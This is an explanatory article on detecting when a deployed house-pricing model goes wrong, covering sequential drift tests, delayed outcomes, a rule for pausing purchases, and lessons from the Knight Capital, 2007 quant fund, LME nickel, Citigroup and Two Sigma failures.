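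The prices that owners later get elsewhere after declining an offer are stronger evidence, because real buyers have paid them. Zillow tracked these prices, so a large firm can collect them. With 100 such sales, the firm can measure the average gap between sale price and estimate to within about one percentage point. It should compare that gap with earlier months rather than with zero, because owners are more likely to decline when the model has undervalued their house, and declined houses should therefore normally sell for somewhat more than the estimate. If they stop doing so while acceptances are rising, the firm is probably overpaying.

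An established firm can also watch its own sales. While the invented firm waits for its new purchases to resell, it sells about 100 older houses a day and learns each price when the buyer signs. A general fall in prices would show up in those sales within days or weeks. The number of sales may drop before the prices do, because sellers often hold out for the old price at first. Since the firm would have this warning, the loss of $158 million seems close to a worst case for a fall across the whole market. That loss is more realistic for a fault that affects only new offers, such as an oversized overlay or a bad model update, because the older houses would sell as expected and give no warning.

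### Checking every day without crying wolf

The more often a firm tests its data for a shift, the more likely it is to get a false alarm. If a daily test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 250 working days is 92 per cent. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) demonstrated the same problem with a standard statistical bound. Its error rate stayed within the 10 per cent limit when they calculated the bound once, but soon exceeded the limit when they recalculated it as data arrived.

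Their method controls the risk of ever raising a false alarm, however often the firm looks. It also ignores shifts that do no harm. The firm chooses a measure of error and uses past cases to calculate U, a cautious upper estimate of the model's normal error. After each new outcome it calculates L, a cautious lower estimate of the error since launch. It raises an alarm when

L > U + ε

where ε is the amount of deterioration it is willing to tolerate.

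The method works only for errors with a known maximum, and Podkopaev and Ramdas acknowledge that financial losses may have no maximum. A house buyer can avoid this problem by counting how many houses sell for at least 5 per cent less than the model estimated.

The most sensitive of their tests treats monitoring as a series of bets. Imagine starting with $1 and betting, before each sale, that the house will fall short by 5 per cent or more. The firm will tolerate this for up to 20 per cent of houses. Each time it happens the money grows by 80 per cent, and each time it doesn't the money shrinks by 20 per cent. At a rate of exactly 20 per cent the bet is fair:

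0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

The chance of ever turning $1 into $100 through fair bets is at most 1 per cent, so if the money does reach $100, the firm has good reason to think that the true rate is above 20 per cent.

Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 per cent. In normal times, about 16 per cent of houses sell for at least 5 per cent less than the model predicts, and the money shrinks. After prices drop by 4 per cent, that share rises to about 42 per cent, and the money typically reaches $100 after about 40 sales.

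A larger shift makes the money grow faster. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the more harm a shift does, the shorter the expected delay in detecting it. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) adds that a shift takes longer to detect if it comes late, because the test must first overcome the earlier evidence that nothing was wrong. In the example, 25 normal sales shrink the dollar to about 10 cents, and the test then needs about 60 sales after the drop instead of 40.

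A firm can avoid this handicap by starting a new test at every step and acting on the first alarm from any of them. This gives a weaker guarantee, which limits how often false alarms occur on average but still allows for one eventually.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their method on a model that reads handwritten digits. They distorted the digits in three ways, and only moving them off-centre consistently raised the alarm, although this looked the least serious to the human eye. In a test with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of fog consistently raised the alarm. Both results support their argument that a firm should watch for errors rather than for anything that looks different.

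### Conformal test martingales

Another family of tests, conformal test martingales, also uses bets but measures how unusual each new case is. If the model's error on a house is larger than its error on 97 per cent of past houses, that house gets a p-value of about 0.03. While conditions stay the same, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a shift, small ones become more common, and someone who bets on small values makes money. In one experiment in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), the bettor's money in three such tests began to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about 10 to the power of 70 times the starting stake, when 100 times would normally be enough for an alarm.

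However, these tests can also react to harmless changes. If the invented firm gets more requests from a suburb where its model is especially accurate, a test might raise an alarm even though the errors have shrunk. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. It also runs a second test on the inputs alone. If only the main test raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift, and a pricing team would have to question every price. If both do, the inputs have probably changed too much for the model to handle, and the team could stop buying bungalows.

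Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach on three sets of data, counting how many outcomes each needed to detect concept drift:

| Data | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

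WATCH detected shifts three to five times faster than the other method under the stricter guarantee against ever raising a false alarm. Most of that advantage disappeared when both methods could restart, so the choice of method matters much less for a firm that can accept an occasional false alarm.

### When the outcomes come late

In those experiments, the tests received each outcome immediately. At 100 resales a day, the invented firm would collect the 116 to 190 outcomes that WATCH needed in about two days. In one town with five resales a day, the firm would need three to five weeks. For houses bought after the shift, it would first have to wait 90 days for any resales, so even a perfect test would come too late to prevent most of the loss.

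The mental-health simulation shows the same effect. When outcomes were available immediately, an alarm based on the model's precision went off shortly after the decline began. When outcomes arrived a week late, the alarm went off several steps later. With realistic delays of months or years, it never went off during the simulation.

One way to shorten the wait is to combine a few real outcomes with many predicted ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the current error as:

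error implied by predicted outcomes + (real error – predicted error, on cases with known outcomes)

Suppose the invented firm uses a second model to value 1,500 of its recent purchases, and by those values the first model overestimated them by 3 per cent on average. For 100 houses that have sold, the same method gave an overestimate of 2 per cent, but the true figure was 5 per cent. The firm adds this 3-point difference to the 3 per cent for the 1,500 purchases and gets 6 per cent. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, as long as the houses that have sold are typical of the rest.

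The gain in speed is modest. Zhang and colleagues gradually blurred images with noise until a classifier's error passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a test that used only real outcomes. A method that used no real outcomes never raised one. In a similar test with a language model answering questions, the delay fell from about 250 steps to 220. Real outcomes again arrived at every step, so a house buyer would have to add the time it waits for its own outcomes.

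Early resales are rarely typical. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that if the timing of outcomes is unrelated to the model or the result, delays only make the firm's information out of date. If the timing depends on the result, as when the best houses sell first, the information is also biased. In a slowing market, early results may overstate the model's performance more than usual, because only the best houses sell at all.

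It helps to compare the houses the firm bought in July with those it bought in June, each 100 days after purchase, on both price and the share sold. If 90 per cent of a month's 3,000 purchases have normally sold by then and only 80 per cent of the latest batch have, the 300 missing sales are a warning, even if every house that did sell fetched a good price.

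## Whether to pause while the fault is found

After an alarm, staff know that something has changed but not what. Acceptances at the invented firm might jump from 100 to 130 a day because house prices have fallen, a supplier is sending bad data, last night's software release contains a bug, or a manager has added an overlay without telling anyone. Each cause needs a different remedy, and finding the cause can take days. Meanwhile, the firm has to decide whether to keep buying.

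### Finding the fault

Debugging is a series of tests that rule out possible causes. It makes sense to start with the tests that need only the firm's own records, because staff can run them within hours.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken data feed | Price old houses again, fetching their data afresh | Features have changed for no good reason | Repair the feed and withdraw affected offers |
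| Faulty release | Run the old and new versions on recent sales | The old version is closer to the sale prices | Roll back to the old version |
| Overlay | Strip it out and compare the raw estimates with independent valuations | Most of the gap disappears | Remove or shrink the overlay |
| Covariate shift | Compare errors across types of house | Errors are large only for types that were rare in the training data | Decline those houses or price them by hand |
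| Concept drift | Run a simpler model, built on the latest sales, in parallel | The main model is higher even on familiar houses | Retrain, with a temporary overlay until the new version is ready |
| Adverse selection | Compare accepted offers with a random sample of all offers | Estimates are right overall but too high on accepted houses | Inspect more closely and bid less on houses that are hard to price |

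To replay old cases, a developer takes perhaps 200 houses that the firm priced in May, when the model was working well, and prices them twice more on a copy of today's system. The first run uses the features saved in May, such as floor area and age, so any change in the estimates must come from the software. The second run starts from the addresses, so the system has to fetch the features again. If only the second run gives different estimates, the data have changed, perhaps because a supplier has switched to square metres. Some differences are not faults, since an owner may have built an extension.

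A new release is supposed to change the estimates, so a difference does not prove that the release is faulty. The developer has to check which version's estimates are closer to the prices of houses that have sold since.

Staff can easily remove overlays if the firm saved the model's original figures. Suppose independent valuations of 50 recently accepted houses suggest that the values behind the firm's offers are 6 per cent too high, and would have been 2 per cent too high without the overlay. The overlay explains most of the error, but removing it isn't enough because a 2 per cent overestimate still wipes out the planned margin. Staff who find one fault should check how much of the error it explains before they stop looking.

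Comparing slices means measuring the error separately for flats, bungalows, new houses and so on. If flats make up a quarter of recent purchases and the model overvalues them by 12 per cent, the average error is 3 per cent even if every other estimate is right. The developer should then check whether flats were common in the training data. If they were, the market for flats has probably changed, which is concept drift in one slice. If they were rare, the model may never have priced them well.

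The rival model can be crude. It might multiply a house's floor area by the neighbourhood's typical price per square foot over the past month. Its error on a single house might be 8 per cent, against 5 for the main model. But if their errors are independent, the average difference between the two over a day's 1,000 requests should be accurate to within about 0.6 points, so a steady gap of 4 points would be obvious the same day. The rival could be the wrong one, so staff need to know how far apart the two models were in normal months.

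Adverse selection can look like concept drift because the firm overpays for the houses it buys in both cases. In the earlier example, the average error was zero across all offers, but the average overestimate on accepted houses was $14,000. Some adverse selection is always present, so an increase is the warning sign. Retraining on newer sales won't help much if the model still lacks information the owners have.

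### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American broker, tried to find a fault while its system kept trading, and lost more than $460 million. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings. The fault was in software that routed orders to exchanges, not in a pricing model, but Knight's staff also had to choose whether to stop the system while they looked for the fault.

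The router split each customer's order into smaller ones. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. On the eighth server the flag still started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

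At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and short positions in others worth $3.15 billion. Senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could stop orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where this one came from.

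The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Orders on those servers then started Power Peg too, and the problem got worse.

Knight's rollback failed because the old version was no longer safe to run, though rolling back is normally a sensible remedy for a bad release. A test on a copy of the system disconnected from the market could have shown this without losing money. Knight instead tried the rollback on the live market, where it was losing an average of about $10 million a minute.

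The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

### The pause rule

A firm can work out that guidance in advance. Let p be the probability that the model has a fault, m the gain per sale if the model is sound, and l the loss per sale if it isn't. N is the number of sales the firm would make while staff look for the fault. (For a firm that buys houses, each "sale" is a purchase from an owner.) F is the fixed cost of pausing, such as compensation to partners and advertising for the relaunch.

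If the firm carries on, it can expect to earn

N × [(1 – p)m – pl]

If it pauses, it makes no sales and loses F. Pausing is better when

–F > N × [(1 – p)m – pl]

Dividing by N and rearranging gives the rule:

p > (m + F/N) / (m + l)

The invented firm earns $7,000 a house if its model is sound and loses $17,500 a house if prices have fallen by a little over 6 per cent. If pausing has no fixed cost, the firm should pause once the chance that the model is wrong exceeds 7,000/24,500, or 29 per cent. It can be right to pause even when the model is more likely to be right than wrong, because a bad purchase loses two and a half times what a good one earns.

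If a pause has a fixed cost of $2 million and the diagnosis takes five days, during which the firm would buy 500 houses, F/N is $4,000 and the threshold rises to 45 per cent. With a 20-day diagnosis, the threshold would be only 33 per cent because the fixed cost is spread over 2,000 houses. With a one-day diagnosis, it would be above 100 per cent, so a pause could not pay. The firm can therefore keep buying while it runs quick tests, but it has a stronger reason to pause for a long investigation.

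Even a short test would have lost Knight too much money. Suppose its router normally earned $100,000 a minute, probably an overestimate, and disconnecting it for 45 minutes would have cost another $5 million in compensation and lost customers. With losses running at $10 million a minute, Knight should have disconnected the router once the chance of a serious fault passed about 2 per cent. A huge position in an account with a $2 million limit was easily enough evidence that the chance was higher than that.

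The rule is useful only if staff can roughly estimate p, and past alarms are a starting point. Suppose the invented firm has five serious faults in ten years and its acceptance alarm catches all of them. In the same period, the alarm also goes off four times by chance and ten times because of harmless changes, such as a better app or a rival leaving town. Faults therefore account for 5 of the 19 alarms, or 26 per cent.

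With p at 26 per cent, the firm is just below the lower threshold and can expect a small profit from another day's buying. It can use the day to have analysts value 50 accepted houses. This test might show a large gap in 90 per cent of faulty cases and 10 per cent of sound ones. A large gap would then raise p to about 76 per cent, and the firm should pause. Without one, p would fall to about 4 per cent.

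Three of the rule's assumptions matter for house buyers:

- The rule assumes that the firm buys equally quickly either way. If a fault attracts 130 owners a day instead of 100, the 29 per cent threshold drops to 24.
- It treats every purchase missed during a pause as lost. If half the owners would still sell to the firm afterwards, the threshold drops to 14 per cent.
- It values a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained. A firm with thin reserves should stop sooner, because a fault affects all its purchases at once instead of averaging out.

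When several faults are possible, l should be their average loss, weighted by how likely each one is.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A firm can also restrict its buying while staff look for the fault. The table compares four choices over five days, on the assumption that p is 40 per cent, a full pause costs $2 million, partial measures avoid this cost, and owners haven't noticed any change in prices.

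| Choice | If the model is sound | If it is faulty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | +$3.5 million | –$8.75 million | –$1.4 million |
| Pause | –$2 million | –$2 million | –$2 million |
| Buy a fifth as many houses | +$0.7 million | –$1.75 million | –$0.28 million |
| Cut every offer by $10,000 | +$2.55 million | –$1.13 million | +$1.08 million |

Carrying on does better than a full pause here, as the rule predicts when p is below 45 per cent, but both partial measures do better still. Buying fewer houses helps only because it avoids the fixed cost. Without that cost, a firm that expects to lose money on each purchase does better to stop, and one that expects to make money does better to continue at full speed. Buying a small number of houses also provides new evidence about which owners accept.

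Cutting offers appears to be the best choice because each purchase then earns $17,000 if the model is sound and loses only $7,500 if it isn't. This calculation uses the earlier example, in which a $10,000 cut reduced acceptances from 100 a day to 30. But if prices have fallen and owners know it, many more will accept. With 90 acceptances a day in the faulty case, the average gain shrinks to about $180,000. Adverse selection also makes $17,000 an optimistic estimate. A fixed cut offers little protection from a broken data feed, which could overvalue a house by any amount.

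If only one town shows signs of trouble, the firm can pause there. It buys about 25 houses in a town over five days. If staff can work on other towns in the meantime, the fixed cost might be $20,000, which gives a threshold of 32 per cent. The developer should first check that the other towns don't share the suspected fault, since their prices may depend on the same data supplier.

### August 2007, when stopping was costly

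The strongest evidence against stopping a model hastily comes from funds that use models to trade shares. Many of these quant funds bought some shares and bet against others, so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little overall effect on them. In the second week of August 2007 they suffered extraordinary losses, and some cut their positions just before prices recovered.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records for *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007), so they simulated a simple strategy. Each day it bought shares that had lagged the market the day before and bet against those that had beaten it, on the assumption that both would reverse. They assumed $8 of positions for every $1 of investors' money, to reflect how much funds were borrowing. The strategy gained 2.0 per cent on Monday, then lost 4.6, 11.3 and 11.4 per cent on the next three days.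 On Friday it gained 23.7 per cent.

Adding up the daily returns shows how much depended on when a fund stopped:

| What the fund did | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Kept trading at full size | –1.7% |
| Halved its positions on Wednesday evening | –7.8% |
| Closed everything on Wednesday evening | –14.0% |
| Closed everything on Thursday evening | –25.4% |

These are simulated returns before trading costs. Compounding them changes the first result to –5.5 per cent but does not change the order of the results.

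Khandani and Lo used their strategy to locate the fault, much as a pricing firm might use a rival model. Share, bond and currency indices had not moved unusually on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general market shock could not explain the losses. When they split shares by company size, they found the worst losses among some groups of medium-sized companies, which such funds favoured. They concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold its positions quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then cut their own positions and pushed prices further. Khandani and Lo called these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous".

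*The Black Swan in Quantitative Equity* (Kane and Enos, 2008) described the same pattern from inside a fund. Their fund lost 4 per cent on each of 8 and 9 August, although the standard deviation of its daily returns had been 0.23 per cent. The correlation between its returns and those of a simple short-term strategy rose from 18 per cent in January to July to 84 per cent in the first half of August, which suggested that many funds were selling at once. Kane and Enos argued that a modest 10 per cent cut might be sensible for one fund but hurt all of them when every fund made it.

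A later paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), added that traders who normally absorb such selling temporarily withdrew, beginning on 8 August.

Reports at the time fit the simulation. On 9 August, the day before the rebound, a news story reproduced in *2nd goldman hedge fund is in trouble* (2007) reported that Tykhe Capital had lost about 20 per cent that month. One of its investors said it was cutting its borrowing from $4 to $1 for each $1 of capital. Institutional Investor's *the next quant meltdown* reports that Tykhe eventually closed.

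Renaissance Technologies stuck with its models. De Sa'Pinto (2007) reported that one of its funds lost 8.7 per cent in early August but was likely to finish the month level or ahead. Investors who withdrew from a Highbridge fund around 10 August missed a similar recovery. Yet Man Group's AHL fund, which cut its positions, also regained more than half of its August losses by the 27th. AHL followed price trends in futures, so the comparison is loose, but cutting positions did not cost every fund equally.

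Renaissance's main fund, Medallion, had lost almost $1 billion, about a fifth of its value, and executives were about to sell when the market recovered, according to a press account in The Reformed Broker's *The Billion-Dollar Lesson* (2016). The fund gained 85.9 per cent that year. The account concludes that people shouldn't meddle with the models, but if the market had recovered a day or two later, Renaissance might have sold at the worst moment.

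Most managers following the pause rule would not have held on. On Wednesday evening, a manager using the simulated strategy would normally have expected to gain about 1.2 per cent over the next two days, based on its average return in 2006. If the losses continued at Thursday's rate, the fund would lose about 23 per cent. The manager should therefore have closed the positions if the probability of continued losses, p, was above about 5 per cent. Holding on earned 12 per cent over the two days, and a manager who had foreseen this gain should have closed the positions only if p was above 35 per cent. Recognising forced selling was therefore valuable because it raised the expected gain, m, as well as lowering p.

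Funds have since tried to build that test. In *The August of our Discontent* (2017), AQR, a large quant manager that was itself badly hit, says it watches whether strategies that normally move in opposite directions start moving together. It finds such signals better at identifying a sell-off in progress than at predicting one, but "still not so great" and too dependent on the single example of 2007.

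A fund also needs enough money to keep its positions after a large loss, because lenders can demand repayment whatever the manager thinks of the model. AQR advises choosing positions small enough to keep through the worst periods. In Bloomberg View's *How the Next Quant Fund Crisis Will Unfold* (2017), Aaron Brown, AQR's chief risk officer during the crisis, estimates that about a quarter of quant share funds closed a year or more later, despite the quick rebound, though he attributes many of the withdrawals to investors' losses elsewhere.

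For a house buyer, the experience of 2007 is a better argument against dumping houses than against pausing purchases. The quant funds reduced risk by selling what they held, at prices their own selling had pushed down. A house buyer that pauses keeps its houses and can sell them at an ordinary pace. It may lose the margin on the purchases it misses, but house prices are unlikely to fall and recover within a week. Opendoor did almost the opposite in the slowdown of August 2026, when it kept buying and priced its houses to sell quickly.

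### Starting again

Once the invented firm has paused, it can't get the $2 million back, so F drops out of the rule. The firm should then stay closed while p is above 29 per cent, even though p had to reach 45 per cent to justify pausing. It should wait until p is somewhat below 29 per cent before reopening, because if it restarts by mistake, it may have to pay for a second pause.

The best way to lower p is to find the cause. A convincing explanation accounts for the size of the error, when it began and which houses it affected. A bug in a release from 3 June can't explain bad offers made in May. Staff should also ask where else the same weakness might exist. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend test of its recovery systems using artificial data. One desk was still using the test data when trading resumed on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight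 added a check for test data to its list and changed that desk's system, but according to the SEC it did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

Sometimes nobody can find the cause. At $700,000 a day in lost margin, waiting indefinitely could cost more than the fault, so managers should set a date to review the pause. If most of the tests have found no fault by then, p may be low enough to reopen. If it isn't, the firm can buy a few houses at prices set by hand. Five analysts taking 20 minutes a house could price about 120 offers in an eight-hour day.

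Developers should test a fix on recent sales that they did not use to create it. If they tune the model on sales from the first half of June, they can test it on those from the second half. A test on 100 sales would reveal most of a 4 per cent overestimate but might miss one of half a per cent. They should also run the repaired model on the cases that set off the alarm. If it makes much the same offers, the fix has not worked.

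Past sales can't show which owners will accept the new offers, so the firm should restart with a small volume. At 20 purchases a day, it would have 60 houses after three days, enough for a useful set of independent valuations. If the fix has failed, the firm will lose about $1 million on those houses, compared with $5.25 million at full volume. If the fix works, the slow start costs $1.68 million in missed margin. By the same arithmetic as before, starting slowly is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is above 29 per cent, or if the firm can't afford the larger loss. A team that is confident in its fix should therefore keep each step short, moving to 50 purchases a day and then 100 as soon as the checks come back.

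Someone other than the person who built the fix should approve the restart. Developers want their own repairs to work, and they tend to test for the problems they already had in mind. The reviewer should have no purchasing target to meet, and should see the test results and confirm that every server is running the tested version. In the SEC's view, a written procedure requiring a simple second check of Knight's installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the loss.

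## Do warnings reach someone who can stop the model?

A firm can spot a fault quickly and have a sensible rule for pausing, yet still lose money because the person who sees the alarm can't stop the model or reach someone who can. At Knight, staff generally didn't read the 97 e-mails that identified the fault. At Zillow, analysts allegedly complained to managers who did nothing. British and American regulators have since examined three more failures, at a metals exchange, a bank and an investment manager. All three firms failed to act on warnings, though only the investment manager's case involved a faulty prediction model.

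### The nickel market on 8 March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) sets reference prices for much of the world's metal trade. Its software had price bands, which automatically rejected orders too far from recent prices. One band limited the gap between consecutive trades, and a wider one limited price moves over a longer period.

On Monday 7 March 2022, the price of nickel for delivery in three months rose from about $30,000 a tonne to $50,300. Russia, a large producer, had just invaded Ukraine, and traders who had bet on lower prices were buying to limit their losses. The *Final Notice* (2025) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reports that senior managers considered a price limit and a suspension that day but decided to wait. They told the FCA they would see where the price stood between 8 and 9 the next morning.

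A trading operations team in Hong Kong, usually two people, monitored the market overnight. Nobody told them that managers were thinking about a suspension. Their only specific instruction about the price bands was that they might have to suspend the bands if the price kept rising.

| London time, 8 March | Event |
|---|---|
| 1.00 a.m. | Trading opens |
| 1.22, 2.54 and 4.42 a.m. | The Hong Kong team e-mails news of the rising price to mailboxes that nobody monitors at night |
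| 4.49 a.m. | The price passes $60,000 and the team switches off the bands |
| 5.04 a.m. | The team e-mails operations managers in London to tell them |
| About 5.30 a.m. | A board member wakes up and sees the price on his phone |
| 6.07 a.m. | He tells senior colleagues that the LME needs to suspend the market |
| 6.08 a.m. | The price reaches $101,365 |
| 7.30 a.m. | Senior staff meet and decide to suspend trading |
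| 8.15 a.m. | The suspension begins |

Senior managers did not learn that the bands had been off until about 9 March.

The Hong Kong team could have called managers at any time, but never considered doing so before switching off the bands. The LME had given the team little guidance on when to call, because managers did not want to be "prescriptive". It had trained the team to look for typing errors and faulty algorithms, and the team believed it should leave a rise caused by genuine orders to the market. Two people on a night shift could therefore remove the market's only automatic protection against sudden price moves, while only executives could suspend trading.

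On 7 March, after the Shanghai exchange halted its own nickel trading, the night staff asked colleagues in London whether the LME should consider a circuit breaker. They replied that the LME didn't use them. The operations team had also reported in October 2021 that its months-long practice of switching off the bands in volatile markets left the exchange exposed to mistaken trades, but the practice continued.

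The LME had never made clear to these staff what the bands were for. The Court of Appeal's *Elliott Associates LP v The London Metal Exchange* (2024) describes them as a check that unusual orders were intentional, since traders could confirm an order and have it accepted. The FCA held that the bands were also meant to restrain sudden price moves caused by genuine orders. If the bands only checked intent, switching them off in a fast market removed an obstacle to trade, but if they were also meant to restrain prices, it removed a protection the market needed at that moment.

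It is hard to say how much a telephone call would have helped. The wider band had limited price moves to $6,000 an hour, which would have allowed a rise of roughly $8,000 over the 79 minutes between its suspension and the peak. The price rose by $41,365. But the FCA found that the largest cause of the volatility was trading outside the exchange, which the LME could not see. According to Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025), the LME has also stressed that the FCA did not find that the bands could have prevented the disorder. Senior staff also took two hours to stop trading after they learned about the price.

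The LME later introduced a 15 per cent limit on daily price moves. The FCA fined the LME £9,245,900, its first fine against a recognised investment exchange.

The LME also cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $13.4 billion. Otherwise it would have had to demand $19.75 billion in security from its members, and it feared that several would default. Elliott, an investment firm, said the cancellation cost it about $456 million in profit. One of its arguments was that the LME's chief executive had irrationally failed to notice that the bands were off. The courts ruled for the LME. City AM's *Elliott’s appeal over London Metal Exchange nickel shutdown dismissed* (2024) quotes the Court of Appeal as saying that the law required the exchange to have the power to cancel trades after an extreme price move. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025,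 according to the LME's *Judicial review*. A house buyer cannot cancel its signed contracts this way, so it depends more on stopping in time.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in London, a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. This created an order for $444 billion. A price feed had failed, so the software used a price of –1 and displayed a value of –58 million. The trader carried on because 58 million was the figure they expected to see.

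The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces what happened to the order:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader's original basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks, which a trader cannot lift | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

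Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in the 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the order. It lost $48 million, and an index of European shares briefly fell about 4 per cent.

The trader dismissed all the soft warnings with one click. The pop-up box contained 711 messages and showed 18 at a time, so reading them all would have taken about 40 screens. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom and showed only a message that the software couldn't find the value. A second box then showed the correct remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A hard block on the total value, like the one Citigroup's New York desk had used since 2013, would have stopped the whole order.

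Human monitoring did worse than the automatic controls, which stopped about 94 per cent of the order by value. The team that usually watched such orders was on leave and had handed over eight minutes earlier to a desk that normally handled clients' orders. That desk received 284 alerts about very large orders and escalated none, while its staff rang colleagues and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. Software at a second monitoring team filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

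Before the 2022 incident, the PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls, and the bank's auditors had reported in 2020 that nobody was monitoring how often traders dismissed soft warnings. In March 2020, staff loosened a limit on price moves from 5 to 15 per cent because of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. On another system, traders changed a limit about 985 times in 14 months without approval, which they didn't know they needed.

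In May 2021, Citigroup's software sent more than a million orders for one company's shares, and an outside exchange noticed first. A bug had disabled the control that should have warned Citigroup's monitoring staff.

The FCA and PRA fined Citigroup a combined £61.6 million. The bank has fixed most of the problems its auditors found. The PRA's outside reviewer judged that senior staff responded promptly and appropriately once they knew about the trade.

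### Two Sigma's unrepaired models

In January 2025, Two Sigma, a New York investment manager, settled SEC charges over weaknesses in its investment models that it had been warned about years earlier. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* reports that its two advisory firms each paid $45 million without admitting or denying the findings. Two Sigma said it had itself reported the problem in 2023 and had since improved its oversight.

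In September 2025 the SEC sued a former Two Sigma modeller, alleging that he secretly changed at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC, the changes made the models largely copy other Two Sigma models while he presented their forecasts as original (*Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers*, 2025). The changes allegedly cost clients at least $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid.

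Federal prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he changed the models' parameters, the settings that determine their forecasts, after the firm had approved them, and that this earned him inflated year-end pay of about $23 million. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, which remain allegations.

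If the four years ended in August 2023, Two Sigma knew about the weaknesses roughly two years before the alleged changes began. Someone needed a deadline for repairing the models and the power to restrict their use if the deadline passed, since an alarm about a single bad forecast would not have solved this problem.

### Why nobody acted

Of the staff on duty, the LME's Hong Kong team knew how to keep an electronic market running and the Citigroup desk knew how to handle clients' orders, but neither had been prepared for the event it faced. Citigroup could have seen this gap in advance from its rota.

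Lack of authority explains more of the LME's failure than Citigroup's. The LME's Hong Kong team could not suspend the market, whereas the Citigroup trader could cancel the order and did so soon after noticing it. Citigroup's larger problem was the number of alerts. The LME also had too many alerts, but there the stream of messages about rejected orders, together with calls from traders who wanted the bands loosened, pushed the Hong Kong team towards allowing more trading.

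A lack of deadlines was a problem at all three firms. Two Sigma reportedly took four years to deal with known weaknesses, Citigroup left its emergency limit in place for more than two years, and the LME was waiting for a new trading platform with no certain launch date.

The evidence that pay discouraged people from acting is weaker. The charges against the Two Sigma modeller and the accounts of Zillow's purchase targets are untested allegations. The FCA found that the LME made no profit from its breaches, and the Citigroup trader simply made a mistake. Staff can also favour volume without a bonus for it. The Hong Kong team did so because they thought their job was to let genuine trades through.

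### An escalation path for the invented firm

The invented firm already has limits for each town and an alarm for total acceptances. It could assign them like this:

| Level | Trigger | Who decides | Time allowed | May do alone | Must tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One town passes a warning limit | Pricing analyst on duty | 4 hours | Hold new offers in that town for a day | Risk officer on duty |
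| 2 | One town passes a stop limit, three towns give warnings in a week, or someone loosens a limit | Risk officer on duty | 1 hour | Pause any town or product | Heads of pricing and risk |
| 3 | The firm-wide alarm goes off, a data fault affects every town, or someone switches off a limit | Chief risk officer or deputy | 30 minutes | Pause all buying | Chief executive at once, the board's risk committee that day |

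A warning that nobody answers in time goes to someone more senior. The risk officer must be able to provide effective challenge, so the officer should not have a purchase target.

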